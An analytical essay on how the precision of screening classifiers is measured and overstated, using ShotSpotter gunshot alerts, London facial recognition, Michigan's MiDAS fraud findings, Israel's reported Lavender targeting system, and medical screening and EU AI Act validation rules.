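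ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection network, is a well-documented example. According to the New York police policy document *ShotSpotter* (2026), at least three sensors must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before a short recording goes to the company's review centre. An employee there listens and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The flag is the alert that police receive, so its precision depends on the human listener as well as the software.

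### The vendor's 97 percent

SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, counts an alert as correct unless a client reports a possible error and the company's own review confirms the error. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which SoundThinking commissioned, put accuracy at 97.69 percent for the 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021. The auditors worked from the company's alert counts, its clients' error reports and a sample of its monthly summaries. Edgeworth Economics used the same method for 2022 and got 97.63 percent.

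Neither figure measures precision, because the errors include gunfire that the sensors missed, gunfire that the listeners dismissed, and alerts placed more than 25 metres from the shot. Recorded false alerts made up 0.36 percent of alerts, or about 2,400 in three years, so the records imply a precision of 99.6 percent.

That figure treats silence as confirmation. If clients report only some false alerts, then:

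recorded precision = 1 − (share of alerts that are false × share of false alerts that clients report and the company accepts)

The second share is unknown, and the recorded 0.36 percent is compatible with very different systems:

| Share of false alerts reported and accepted | True precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 2% | 82% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 28% |

Edgeworth's auditors recognized part of this problem. They recalculated accuracy without the clients who reported the fewest potential errors relative to their alerts. Dropping every client at or below the tenth percentile lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in each year. The largest fall was in 2019, from 97.39 to 96.65 percent. They also recalculated accuracy as if these clients had reported as often as the client at the fifth or tenth percentile and every extra report was a genuine error.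 Accuracy again fell by less than one percentage point. The auditors concluded that accuracy does not appear to be sensitive to how readily clients report potential errors.

I read the same numbers less favourably – or rather, anyone can, by looking at the error rate instead of the accuracy.

When Edgeworth removes the lowest-reporting clients, the 2019 error rate rises by more than a quarter, from 2.61 to 3.35 percent, and the increases in 2020 and 2021 are similar. By a rough calculation, those clients must have received at least a fifth of all alerts while reporting almost no errors.

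The check also compares clients only with one another. If every police force reports only one in fifty of its false alerts, removing the least diligent forces will not reveal the underreporting, because the rest report just as few. Testing the assumption itself would require investigating a random sample of alerts that drew no complaint.

Officers who find an empty street usually cannot tell what made the noise, so police have little reason to complain about most false alerts. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article by the forensic science chief of the Cook County public defender's office, argues that the company largely skipped validation testing and error-rate analysis. In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking rejects the claims that it has never published validation results and that Edgeworth's audit is unreliable.

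### What New York police found at the scene

New York's police record what officers find when they respond to an alert. For June 2023, the New York City Comptroller counted these outcomes:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, for example firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Precision was between 13 percent (122 of 940), if every unresolved alert was wrong, and 95 percent (893 of 940), if every one was right. These worst-case bounds for unchecked flags are very wide because officers could not determine whether four in five alerts were correct.

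Even the upper bound is below the 99.6 percent implied by the company's records. The 47 unfounded alerts alone make up 5 percent of the total, about fourteen times the 0.36 percent that Edgeworth reports across all clients. New York may be an unusually difficult city, or 2023 an unusual year, but a gap would also be expected if police forces seldom report the false alerts they identify to the company.

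Both sides have treated the unconfirmed alerts as if their status were known. In NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), Brad Lander, then the comptroller, described nearly 87 percent of alerts as false positives that send officers out to car backfires and other loud noises, although his auditors had confirmed only 5 percent of alerts as false positives.

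The police and the company object that gunfire often leaves no evidence, so an alert may be correct even if officers find nothing. In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) quotes the police explanation that a revolver keeps its shell casings and that casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay there. Many alerts come at night, when officers have little or no access to privately owned cameras. The company adds that gunmen may pick up their casings, that witnesses often refuse to talk and that not every shooting hits someone.

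That is a good argument against the 13 percent figure, but it does not support 97 percent. It means that the reference standard misses many real shootings, so we still don't know how many of the 771 alerts were real. The company also sent the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts that, it says, even an untrained listener can recognise as gunshots. Some unconfirmed alerts were therefore probably real. But the company chose the examples, and listening to a recording repeats the judgement that produced the alert.

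The police say that later investigation can confirm an alert that officers could not confirm at the scene. The auditors could not test this because the police do not record when an unconfirmed alert is later confirmed. Recording this would take little effort and would narrow the bounds on precision.

### Emergency calls and a circular argument

SoundThinking often points out that most gunfire is never reported to 911. Its letter cites a police estimate that 75 to 80 percent of shooting incidents in New York go unreported, and Edgeworth's audits cite a Brookings Institution figure of 88 percent.

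An independent estimate of the share of real shootings that lead to a 911 call would allow an estimate of precision. Of the 122 confirmed alerts in June 2023, 89 had a matching 911 call. The auditors say that a call reporting a shooting was enough to confirm an alert, so under that rule no unconfirmed alert had a matching call. If 20 to 25 percent of real shootings lead to a call, 89 calls imply 356 to 445 real shootings and a precision of 38 to 47 percent. If only 12 percent do, precision would be 79 percent.

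But the Brookings figure comes from ShotSpotter data, and comparing alerts with calls measures unreported gunfire only if the alerts are gunfire. In June 2023, 851 of the 940 alerts, or 91 percent, had no matching call among the confirmed cases. The records are consistent both with New Yorkers failing to report nine shootings in ten and with most alerts being false, so the conclusion a reader draws depends on whether they already trust the alerts.

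The same difficulty affects a St Louis County study that the company cites. Police there learned of four times as many gunshot incidents in areas with ShotSpotter as in comparable areas without it. Some of the additional incidents may be real gunfire that residents did not report, and some may be false alerts.

### A contract score that ignores false alerts

New York's contract requires a score of at least 90 percent, which the comptroller's auditors describe with this formula:

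score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The score resembles sensitivity, but its numerator counts every alert, whether or not there was a shot. A false alert adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so it raises the score whenever the company has missed at least one shooting.

In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5 more. Its score was 105 out of 135, or 78 percent. If the company had sent another 165 false alerts, the score would have risen to 270 out of 300, the required 90 percent. If only 21 of the 105 alerts were real, the system caught 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41 percent.

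Misses are also hard to count. The company learns of a missed shooting when police tell it about one reported by a caller or a patrol. Sensors delete their audio after 24 hours, and NYPD says that company staff can search it for a missed shot only if someone presents evidence of one. The formula therefore omits shots that neither the system nor a resident reported.

Comptroller Lander said that the contract has no penalties for false alerts. SoundThinking replied to a broader claim, saying it is "wholly incorrect" that the contract lacks performance standards and penalties. The contract's penalty is a credit worth two weeks' fees for any borough whose score falls below 90 percent in at least two months of a quarter. False alerts can't trigger this penalty because they can only raise the score.

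This gives the company an incentive to send doubtful alerts, though that is not evidence that it does so. Its listeners dismiss most of the sounds they receive. But in the first half of 2023, the scores rose above 90 percent in all five boroughs while police confirmed only 8 to 13 percent of alerts, down from 17 and 20 percent in the two months that auditors sampled in 2022. More lenient listeners would produce that pattern, but so would fewer shootings, a different season or less thorough police searches.

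### Contract decisions since the audit

The comptroller's auditors recommended that New York not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. Lander refused to register the renewal in February 2025, but on procedural grounds, because it contained an option for an extra year. Two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement lists an average monthly accuracy of 94 percent for 2024 next to the contract's 90 percent target, which suggests that the 94 percent figure is the contract score.

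Other cities have also continued to buy gunshot detection without a settled figure for its precision. Detroit's council voted five to four to renew its ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Chicago has gone two years without a system. In November 2026, its council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026).

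Phoenix voted in December 2026 to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a competing product. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that an internal police evaluation credited FireFLY with cutting response times in the targeted areas from 18 minutes to 12. This claimed benefit does not show how many of the alerts were gunfire.

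An evaluation in Fayetteville, North Carolina, could not compare the accuracy of alerts with that of calls. The Wilson Center, a research centre at Duke University's law school, had no confirmation rates for alerts and no comparable outcomes for shootings reported only by callers. Responders found fewer victims and less evidence after alerts without a matching call, which might reflect false alarms or less serious shootings.

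According to Smart Cities Dive, Lander has proposed reducing the vendor's fee if, for example, more than half of alerts do not relate to a confirmed shooting. This would make false alerts costly to the vendor, but it would also penalize the vendor for real gunfire that left no trace, and the city would pay less whenever its officers searched less carefully. Basing the fee on a random sample of alerts, investigated by someone with no stake in the result, would avoid both problems.

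### Facial recognition: errors per face and errors per alert

Live facial recognition produces better records, because an officer can stop a person the system flags and check who they are. The published error rate still depends heavily on which denominator is used.

University of Essex researchers Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the London Metropolitan Police's early facial recognition trials. The software produced 42 usable matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and lost 4 people in the crowd. They checked the other 22 and found that 8 were correct matches and 14 were not. The police preferred to count errors as a share of all faces scanned, which gave about 0.1 percent. Only 8 of the 42 matches, or 19 percent, were verified as correct. If the 16 rejected matches were all wrong and the 4 lost people were all correct matches, precision would still have been only 29 percent.

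Facial recognition has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 lists about 3.1 million faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. That is about one false alert per 315,000 faces scanned (0.0003 percent) and about one per 208 alerts (0.5 percent), which implies a precision of 99.5 percent.

Both results are very good, but they measure different things. The rate per face describes the risk to a passer-by, and it would be below 0.1 percent even if all 2,077 alerts were false, because there were 3.1 million faces. An officer deciding how to approach someone needs the rate per alert, which is the share of alerts that are wrong.

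The 99.5 percent figure is also correct only if officers established identity at every alert not recorded as false. If they failed to establish it at 100 of those alerts, precision could be as low as 94.7 percent. The uncertainty is still much smaller than in New York's gunshot records, because far fewer flags would be unresolved.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The police called the imbalance statistically insignificant. The count is small, and estimating each group's risk of being wrongly flagged would also require knowing how many people from each group walked past the cameras.

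These records do not include misses. When the software fails to recognise a wanted person, nobody stops them, and the system deletes the face data of anyone who sets off no alert. Only a test with known people, such as the volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's trials, can measure how often this happens. Police could therefore improve their published record by raising the threshold, which would remove some false alerts but add unrecorded misses. New York's gunshot contract has the opposite fault, since it penalises known misses but not false alerts.

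### Michigan: when nobody appealed

In the gunshot records, silence usually comes from police who do not know what happened, whereas a person accused of fraud normally knows whether they lied. Even so, Michigan's unemployment system shows that silence from the accused is not always better evidence of a correct flag than silence from police.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and flagged discrepancies. As the federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer used once their benefits had ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically issue a finding of fraud. The claimant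 then had 30 days to appeal. If they did not, the finding stood, and the state could take their wages and tax refunds to collect the debt and a penalty of up to four times that amount.

The process treated a claimant's failure to respond first as grounds for the finding against them and then as acceptance of it. Many claimants did not respond because they had never seen the notice.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement, and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93 percent. If the review's outcomes are treated as correct, precision was about 7 percent. Some of the reversed cases may have involved real overpayments that resulted from honest mistakes, but the fraud findings in those cases were still wrong, because fraud requires intent.

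If only a tenth of the wrongly accused had appealed and won, the agency's records would have contained about 2,100 reversals. Counting all the other findings as correct would then have given a precision of 91 percent. The formula for unreported gunshot errors gives the same result when appeals replace client complaints.

A staff member could have exposed the problem in the system's first weeks by reviewing the files for 20 randomly chosen findings, about 19 of which would have been wrong.

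### What the records can establish

Operating records measure workload well because measuring it doesn't require judging which flags were right. In June 2023, New York officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they did not confirm, or 3.5 hours for each confirmed shooting. Both figures double if two officers attended each alert. The police reply that officers already on patrol do this work without overtime. That affects the financial cost, but the officers were still unavailable for other calls.

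Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' office, obtained police data on 75,266 New York alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. Police had confirmed 16.57 percent of them, so the comptroller's low figures did not come from choosing unusual months. The defenders also cite similar rates in other cities as evidence against blaming the police response for the low rate in New York. That argument is weaker, because gunfire that leaves no trace would lower confirmation rates everywhere.

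Gunshot alerts rose by 200 to 250 percent around the Fourth of July and by 175 to 375 percent around New Year's Eve, and a smaller share of them were confirmed. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, but people also fire guns to celebrate, and busy officers may search less carefully on those nights.

A trend in confirmations reflects a trend in precision only if investigators keep working in the same way. San Jose, California, reduces this difficulty by settling most of its alerts. It tested a detector made by Flock Safety, another vendor, and Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* gives the results before and after the company recalibrated its sensors in July 2023:

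| | Confirmed gunfire | Confirmed false | Undetermined | Bounds on precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, first four months | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50% to 66% |
| San Jose, after recalibration | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81% to 93% |
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13% to 95% |

The two San Jose ranges do not overlap, so the improvement holds whatever the undetermined alerts were, provided that the police judged the others correctly. The first period had only 123 alerts, but the resulting sampling error is far too small to explain the gap.

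Bounds on precision can also contradict a vendor's claim when most alerts remain unresolved. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts analyzed Boston police records and attributed 16 percent of ShotSpotter alerts to fireworks, balloons, backfiring vehicles and other common city noises, according to Brooklyn Defender Services. If those attributions are right, precision in Boston was at most 84 percent, even if every other alert was a gunshot.

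## The reported 90 percent accuracy of the Lavender targeting system

San Jose's police could verify most gunshot alerts by going to the scene, but an army that bombs the people its software flags has much less chance to find out whether the flags were correct. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli military system that, according to officers who used it, produced lists of people to kill in Gaza. The officers also say that the army checked a random sample of Lavender's flags and found 90 percent of them correct. Few operators of screening systems do this kind of check.

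### The officers' account and the army's denial

The account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. Abraham (2024) published their anonymous testimony in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. +972 also shared the accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's story is not independent confirmation.

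The longer text archived in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gives the officers' account of the system. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and judged that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. From then on, officers could act on a flag without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer, called B., said he spent 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure it was a man.

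The army denies this. It told reporters that it has no AI system for picking out militants or trying to "predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under the procedure it describes, an entry cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target, an analyst has to examine each person independently, an authorised officer has to approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike.

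Part of this dispute is about words. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) recounts that Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet, but a spreadsheet is also a screening classifier if it holds a score for everyone and somebody picks a cut-off. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an army data science centre described a tool that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The lecture, as reported, doesn't name Lavender, but it makes it hard to believe that the army had no predictive tool of this kind.

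The dispute over human review matters more, and the army's records could settle it. If one flag in ten was wrong and analysts examined each person independently, they should have rejected about a tenth of the flags. A rejection rate near zero would support the officers' account. The IDF's statement gives neither a rejection rate nor an accuracy figure.

### What several hundred checks can show

If the officers' description is right, "accuracy" here means precision, because the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had flagged. Sampling error is small. If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correct, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and with 500 checks at the same rate it would be about 2.6 points.

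Even on those terms, 90 percent precision on a list of 37,000 means that 3,700 people were wrongly listed. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from 2,400 to 5,000.

A precision of 90 percent also requires very high specificity in a population of 2.3 million. On a list of 37,000, it allows only 3,700 false flags, about 0.16 percent of non-members, which is a specificity of 99.84 percent. At a specificity of 99.5 percent, there would be about 11,300 false flags, and the precision of the same list would be 69 percent. High specificity is easier to reach here than it sounds, since a score of this kind would presumably flag few women or small children. But a small drop in specificity would still greatly reduce precision, and the margin of 3.4 points does not cover mistakes by the people who did the checking.

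### Checkers who may have used the same evidence

In their published statements, the officers do not explain what evidence the checkers used. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their legal and technical study of Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) list the data available to the system, including phone locations, communications, payments, video footage and family relations. Rehak says the method learns from a few confirmed militants and many unlabelled people. Precision cannot be estimated from such data unless the prevalence of militants is known or assumed, so the manual check is the only direct evidence of it.

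A remark by B. about why the army wanted the system points to a weakness in the 90 percent figure: "We didn't know who the junior operatives were". Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war, so for most people in the sample, the checkers probably had no older file to consult and may have had to rely on much the same calls and contacts that had produced the score.

Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother. Lavender flags the brother because of the phone's history, and a checker who reads that history reaches the same conclusion. B. said that phones passed to a son, a brother or a stranger caused most of Lavender's mistakes. Somebody must have recognised some of these mistakes, so the army's checks were not blind to them. How many the checkers missed is unknown, and it matters a great deal. The formula for the phone links gives the true precision behind a measured 90 percent,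 if the checkers accepted every correct flag and some of the wrong ones:

| Share of wrong flags that checkers accepted | True precision |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% |

The checkers may also have rejected some real members, such as a junior member who was careful with his phone and left too little evidence to convince them. Such errors would put the true precision above 90 percent. But the checkers probably knew that Lavender had flagged these people, which would have made them more likely to confirm the classification.

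The check for male targets offers some independent evidence about precision, which the army could have collected with almost no effort. Officers assumed that neither military wing had women in its ranks, so any woman on the list was an error. If 4 percent of those flagged were women, precision could not have been above 96 percent, and any wrongly flagged men would lower it further. The check is a weak safeguard. If three in ten wrong flags were women, removing them would raise precision from 90 to 93 percent but leave every wrongly flagged man on the list.

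### What counted as membership

Abraham's article gives two descriptions of what the checkers measured. In one, they confirmed "affiliation with Hamas". In the other, which follows B.'s account, 10 percent of the targets were not members of Hamas's military wing. A person could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and ran its police and civil defence services.

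The IDF has stated that its rules permit strikes on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker on the government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but, on that basis alone, is in neither category. Suppose the checkers, making no mistakes, accepted 270 of 300 people as affiliated, and 45 of the 270 were police officers or rescue workers with no military role. Precision would be 90 percent for affiliation but 75 percent (225 of 300) for membership of the military wing.

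Some evidence suggests the looser category was in use. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on them would flag similar people, and checkers using the same definition would have marked those flags as correct. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) names loose definitions of a target and a 10 percent error margin as two separate factors in the harm Lavender caused, but they are hard to separate because the definition determines what counts as an error.

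Another officer said the definition of a Hamas operative was vague, and asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without pay or someone who has left. B. recalled that the army broadened the definition at times, and the system then began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. A precision figure measured before such a change doesn't apply after it.

### A lower threshold after the check

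B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 and that its size also depended on where the army set the threshold. On days when they ran out of targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

If the scores mean anything, the people added by lowering a threshold are less likely to be members than those already above it. Suppose the staff drew their sample when the list had 20,000 names, 18,000 of them correct, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 more:

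| Precision among the 17,000 added | Members on the full list | Precision of the full list |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 29,900 | 81% |
| 50% | 26,500 | 72% |
| 30% | 23,100 | 62% |

The figure of 20,000 is invented, because the officers did not say how long the list was when the staff checked it. Their dates also conflict. The army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one officer said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks after the first few thousand. Another officer, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the check that supposedly justified it.

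An average of 90 percent is also a poor guide to any one person's chance of being a member. Someone who barely passes the threshold might have a 60 percent chance, while others on the list are almost certain to be members. One officer said that the army treated mistakes "statistically". The IDF says that its procedures forbid strikes by category and require an assessment of each strike, which an average cannot replace. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law.

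### The ceiling from a known total

An outsider with no access to the list can still test a claim about its precision, given an estimate of how many members exist. A list cannot contain more true members than there are, so:

precision ≤ number of members ÷ number of people flagged

Commonly quoted estimates from before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 37,000 people were on the list, precision could not have exceeded 68 percent with the lower estimate or 81 percent with the higher one. Reaching even those figures would require Lavender to have flagged every member. If it missed some, precision is the number of members it did flag divided by the 37,000 people on the list:

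| Members in total | Ceiling on precision | Precision if Lavender flagged 80% of members |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 68% | 54% |
| 30,000 | 81% | 65% |
| 33,300 | 90% | 72% |
| 41,600 | 100% | 90% |

The 90 percent figure could still be right, because the estimates cover only Hamas's military wing. Lavender was also meant to identify members of Islamic Jihad, which the IDF says has its own manpower. For the ceiling to rise to 90 percent, Islamic Jihad would need between 3,300 and 8,300 members, depending on which estimate for Hamas is right, and a membership of that size is plausible. The estimates for Hamas are also rough, and the IDF says only that Hamas has "tens of thousands" of militants. A broader definition of membership would raise both the total and the ceiling.

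The 90 percent may also describe a shorter list. If the staff took their sample when Lavender had flagged 20,000 people, 18,000 correct flags would fit easily within any of these membership totals. The ceiling casts doubt on the claim that readers tend to take from the story, that 90 percent of a list of 37,000 people belonged to an armed group. For that to be true, there must have been at least 33,300 members, and either Lavender found nearly all of them or there were many more than the usual estimates suggest.

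The ceiling cannot confirm a high accuracy figure. If there were 50,000 members, it would not rule out any figure, and a list of 37,000 people could still be mostly wrong.

### What a strike leaves to verify

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence checked after each assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, the Spanish edition of his report, says the army dropped this procedure to save time when the targets were low-ranking militants marked by AI. The air force reported whether it had hit the building, but officers often did not know whether the target was dead.

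Three officers knew of a strike on a family's home when the target was absent. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary, that this happened "in many cases". The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, but some of their testimony had already appeared in Abraham's earlier investigations, so the film and the 2024 article may share witnesses. Because targets were sometimes absent, the precision of the list overstates the precision of the strikes. For example, if 90 percent of those listed were members, and the target was at home in four strikes out of five, 72 percent of strikes would have hit a member.

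Identifying a body would establish who died, but not whether that person belonged to an armed group. The dead also cannot appeal their classification, as people wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan could. Membership records captured from Hamas would be better evidence if Lavender had not already used them. They would confirm some names, but a name's absence from incomplete records would prove little.

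Casualty totals do not establish Lavender's precision. According to the headline of an investigation listed on the website of Abraham and Szor's documentary *נז״א*, Israeli military intelligence data indicate that 83 percent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. The remaining 17 percent is not Lavender's precision, because the total includes the families of people correctly flagged and everyone killed in other ways. An 83 percent civilian share would be consistent with a precision of 90 percent if each strike killed about four civilians besides the flagged person, or with a precision of about 50 percent if each strike killed about two.

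If the army kept the several hundred files from the original check, they are still the most useful evidence. Someone with access could recheck them against captured records, using the legal definition of a target. No court or official inquiry appears to have published such a check.

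## Validation evidence required before deployment

The Israeli army approved Lavender's lists after one check of several hundred flags, according to the officers. It has published no rule for how to do such a check or what result would have been too low for approval. Health services have used published rules for screening since the 1960s. The rules for policing, public benefits and other uses outside medicine are newer and require much less.

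### What medical screening programmes have to show

Health services still decide whether to screen for a disease using criteria that Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. *Screening Criteria for a Medical Screening Programme* gives the ten that doctors usually learn. Only two are directly about the test, which should suit the early stage of the disease and be acceptable to the people who take it. The others include whether early treatment helps, whether the health service can handle the extra work and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. None sets a minimum sensitivity or precision, so a committee could apply all ten without asking what share of flags are correct.

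The British version, the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, is stricter and lists 20 conditions. These include a validated test, an agreed cut-off based on how test values are distributed in the target population, an agreed policy for investigating people who test positive, high-quality randomised trials showing that the programme reduces deaths or illness, and a plan for monitoring the programme once it starts. The test should also be "precise", but in laboratory work that word usually means that repeated measurements agree, whereas a classifier's precision is the proportion of its flags that are correct.

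For screening aimed at high-risk groups, the UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* also requires accuracy figures to come from studies in the population where the test is used. The committee's *Evidence review criteria* states that trials may be unfeasible or unethical in some of these groups, but are still the expected standard wherever they are feasible.

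Accuracy gets its most detailed treatment in a paper that the committee funded. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, give 15 principles for testing AI on stored medical images. Several of them deal directly with missing labels and artificial prevalence:

- Evaluators should collect images consecutively or at random, not pick known cases and known non-cases. If the disease is too rare for that, they can take every case from a consecutive series and a random sample of the non-cases.
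- They should report precision at the prevalence found in UK screening, at a threshold justified and fixed in advance.
- The reference standard should be biopsy for people who screened positive and long-term follow-up for those who screened negative. Chalkidou and colleagues note that this reduces verification bias without removing it.
- The test data should be independent of the data used for development, preferably from different hospitals. Data from a later year at the same hospital are a weaker test, because many of the same women come back for screening and their old images may have been used in training.

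They also want developers to limit how often they reuse a test set and to disclose any reuse. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a program on a set with 400 cancers, and every version has a true sensitivity of 80 percent. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best-scoring one, which the developer will want to sell, will score nearly 84 percent by luck.

Studies usually follow a fixed order. Developers start with stored images, often from selected patients, and then test the software on a representative set. A check in live services follows, then a randomised trial and finally a monitored programme. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the early steps of AIMS, a British research programme that evaluated an AI system on past mammograms from five screening services, then tested the feasibility of deploying it in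 an observational study. The later steps are needed because good accuracy doesn't guarantee benefit, as the NHS-Galleri trial showed.

### How STARD and QUADAS-2 treat unverified cases

The STARD guidelines list what researchers should report about an accuracy study. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, the 30 items in the 2015 version include which reference standard the researchers used, whether the test readers were blinded, and how the researchers handled missing data. Reporting became more complete after journals began to use STARD.

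*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends STARD with 18 new or modified items, developed with more than 240 experts and other stakeholders. The items that matter most for precision, listed in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, require researchers to state whether the people applying the reference standard could see the classifier's result. Researchers must also draw a diagram of how many participants reached each stage, which would show a group like the 54 men in the prostate study who met the criterion for a biopsy but never had one. Finally, they must state whether the target condition is as common in their data as in the population where doctors will use the test.

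All of these items require only disclosure, so a study can follow STARD-AI perfectly, report that 40 percent of flags went unverified and that reviewers saw the scores, and still publish a badly biased estimate. Researchers can also leave items blank, and one completed checklist, from a study of sound recordings, has no entry for the intended sample size. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* adds that STARD-AI's effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it, and that its length may discourage adoption.

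QUADAS-2 (Whiting et al., 2011) is a set of questions that reviewers use to judge how likely a study is to be biased. They ask whether all patients received a reference standard, whether it was the same one for everybody, whether the analysis included all patients, and whether the people who applied the standard did so without knowing the test result. A "no" can lead reviewers to rate the study at high risk of bias. That rating gives readers reason to distrust the reported figure, but they still need a correction or worst-case bounds to judge whether it is too high or too low, and by how much.

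### How often published studies fall short

Verification bias was common in imaging research before the current wave of AI. *Verification bias an underrecognized source of error* (2011) reviewed three years of articles in four radiology journals and found 776 that reported sensitivity or specificity. Potential verification bias affected 211 of them (27 percent), and researchers acknowledged it in only about one in six of those 211.

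In 2019, Kim and colleagues examined 516 studies of AI for medical images and found that only 31, or 6 percent, had tested the software on external data. None of the 31 collected data prospectively from a proper patient cohort at several institutions. Chalkidou and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which 2 of 171 papers gave a sample size calculation, and a review of software for diabetic eye disease in which 8 of 11 studies relied on one of two public image collections. In one of these collections, only 4 percent of the images were of insufficient quality, so it may not resemble what a screening clinic produces.

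The best evidence that weak designs inflate accuracy comes from comparing weak and strong studies of similar software, as Freeman and colleagues did for breast screening in a 2021 review in the *BMJ*. In all five small studies (1,086 women, 520 with cancer), the AI was more accurate than a radiologist reading the same images in a laboratory. Three large studies (79,910 women) compared AI with radiologists' original decisions in practice, and 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, while all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Those systems are now old, and newer software did well alongside radiologists in MASAI.

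Lijmer and colleagues found in 1999 that case-control studies of medical tests reported a diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a flag among cases divided by the odds among non-cases) about three times as high as studies of ordinary patients did. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 80 percent, an error of that size would make a specificity of 90 percent look like 96 percent. At a prevalence of 0.5 percent, the calculated precision would then be 10 percent when the true precision was 4 percent.

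Prospective studies are still scarce, even in mammography, which probably has the best evidence of any field that uses screening classifiers. *Transforming Breast Imaging*, a 2025 overview of 28 systematic reviews of AI in mammography, found that the trials and other clinical studies were limited in number, size and rigour.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, border control, credit scoring and public benefits. *Article 15* requires developers to design these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

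The article doesn't specify a metric, so the developer of the classifier in the million-person example could truthfully declare 99 percent accuracy even though more than two in three of its flags are wrong. Other articles help a little by requiring developers to test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, on sufficiently representative data. A regulator could read this as requiring developers to measure precision at field prevalence, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly, and it doesn't require anyone to check unflagged cases.

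These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as policing and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that buys a classifier in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 15 applied.

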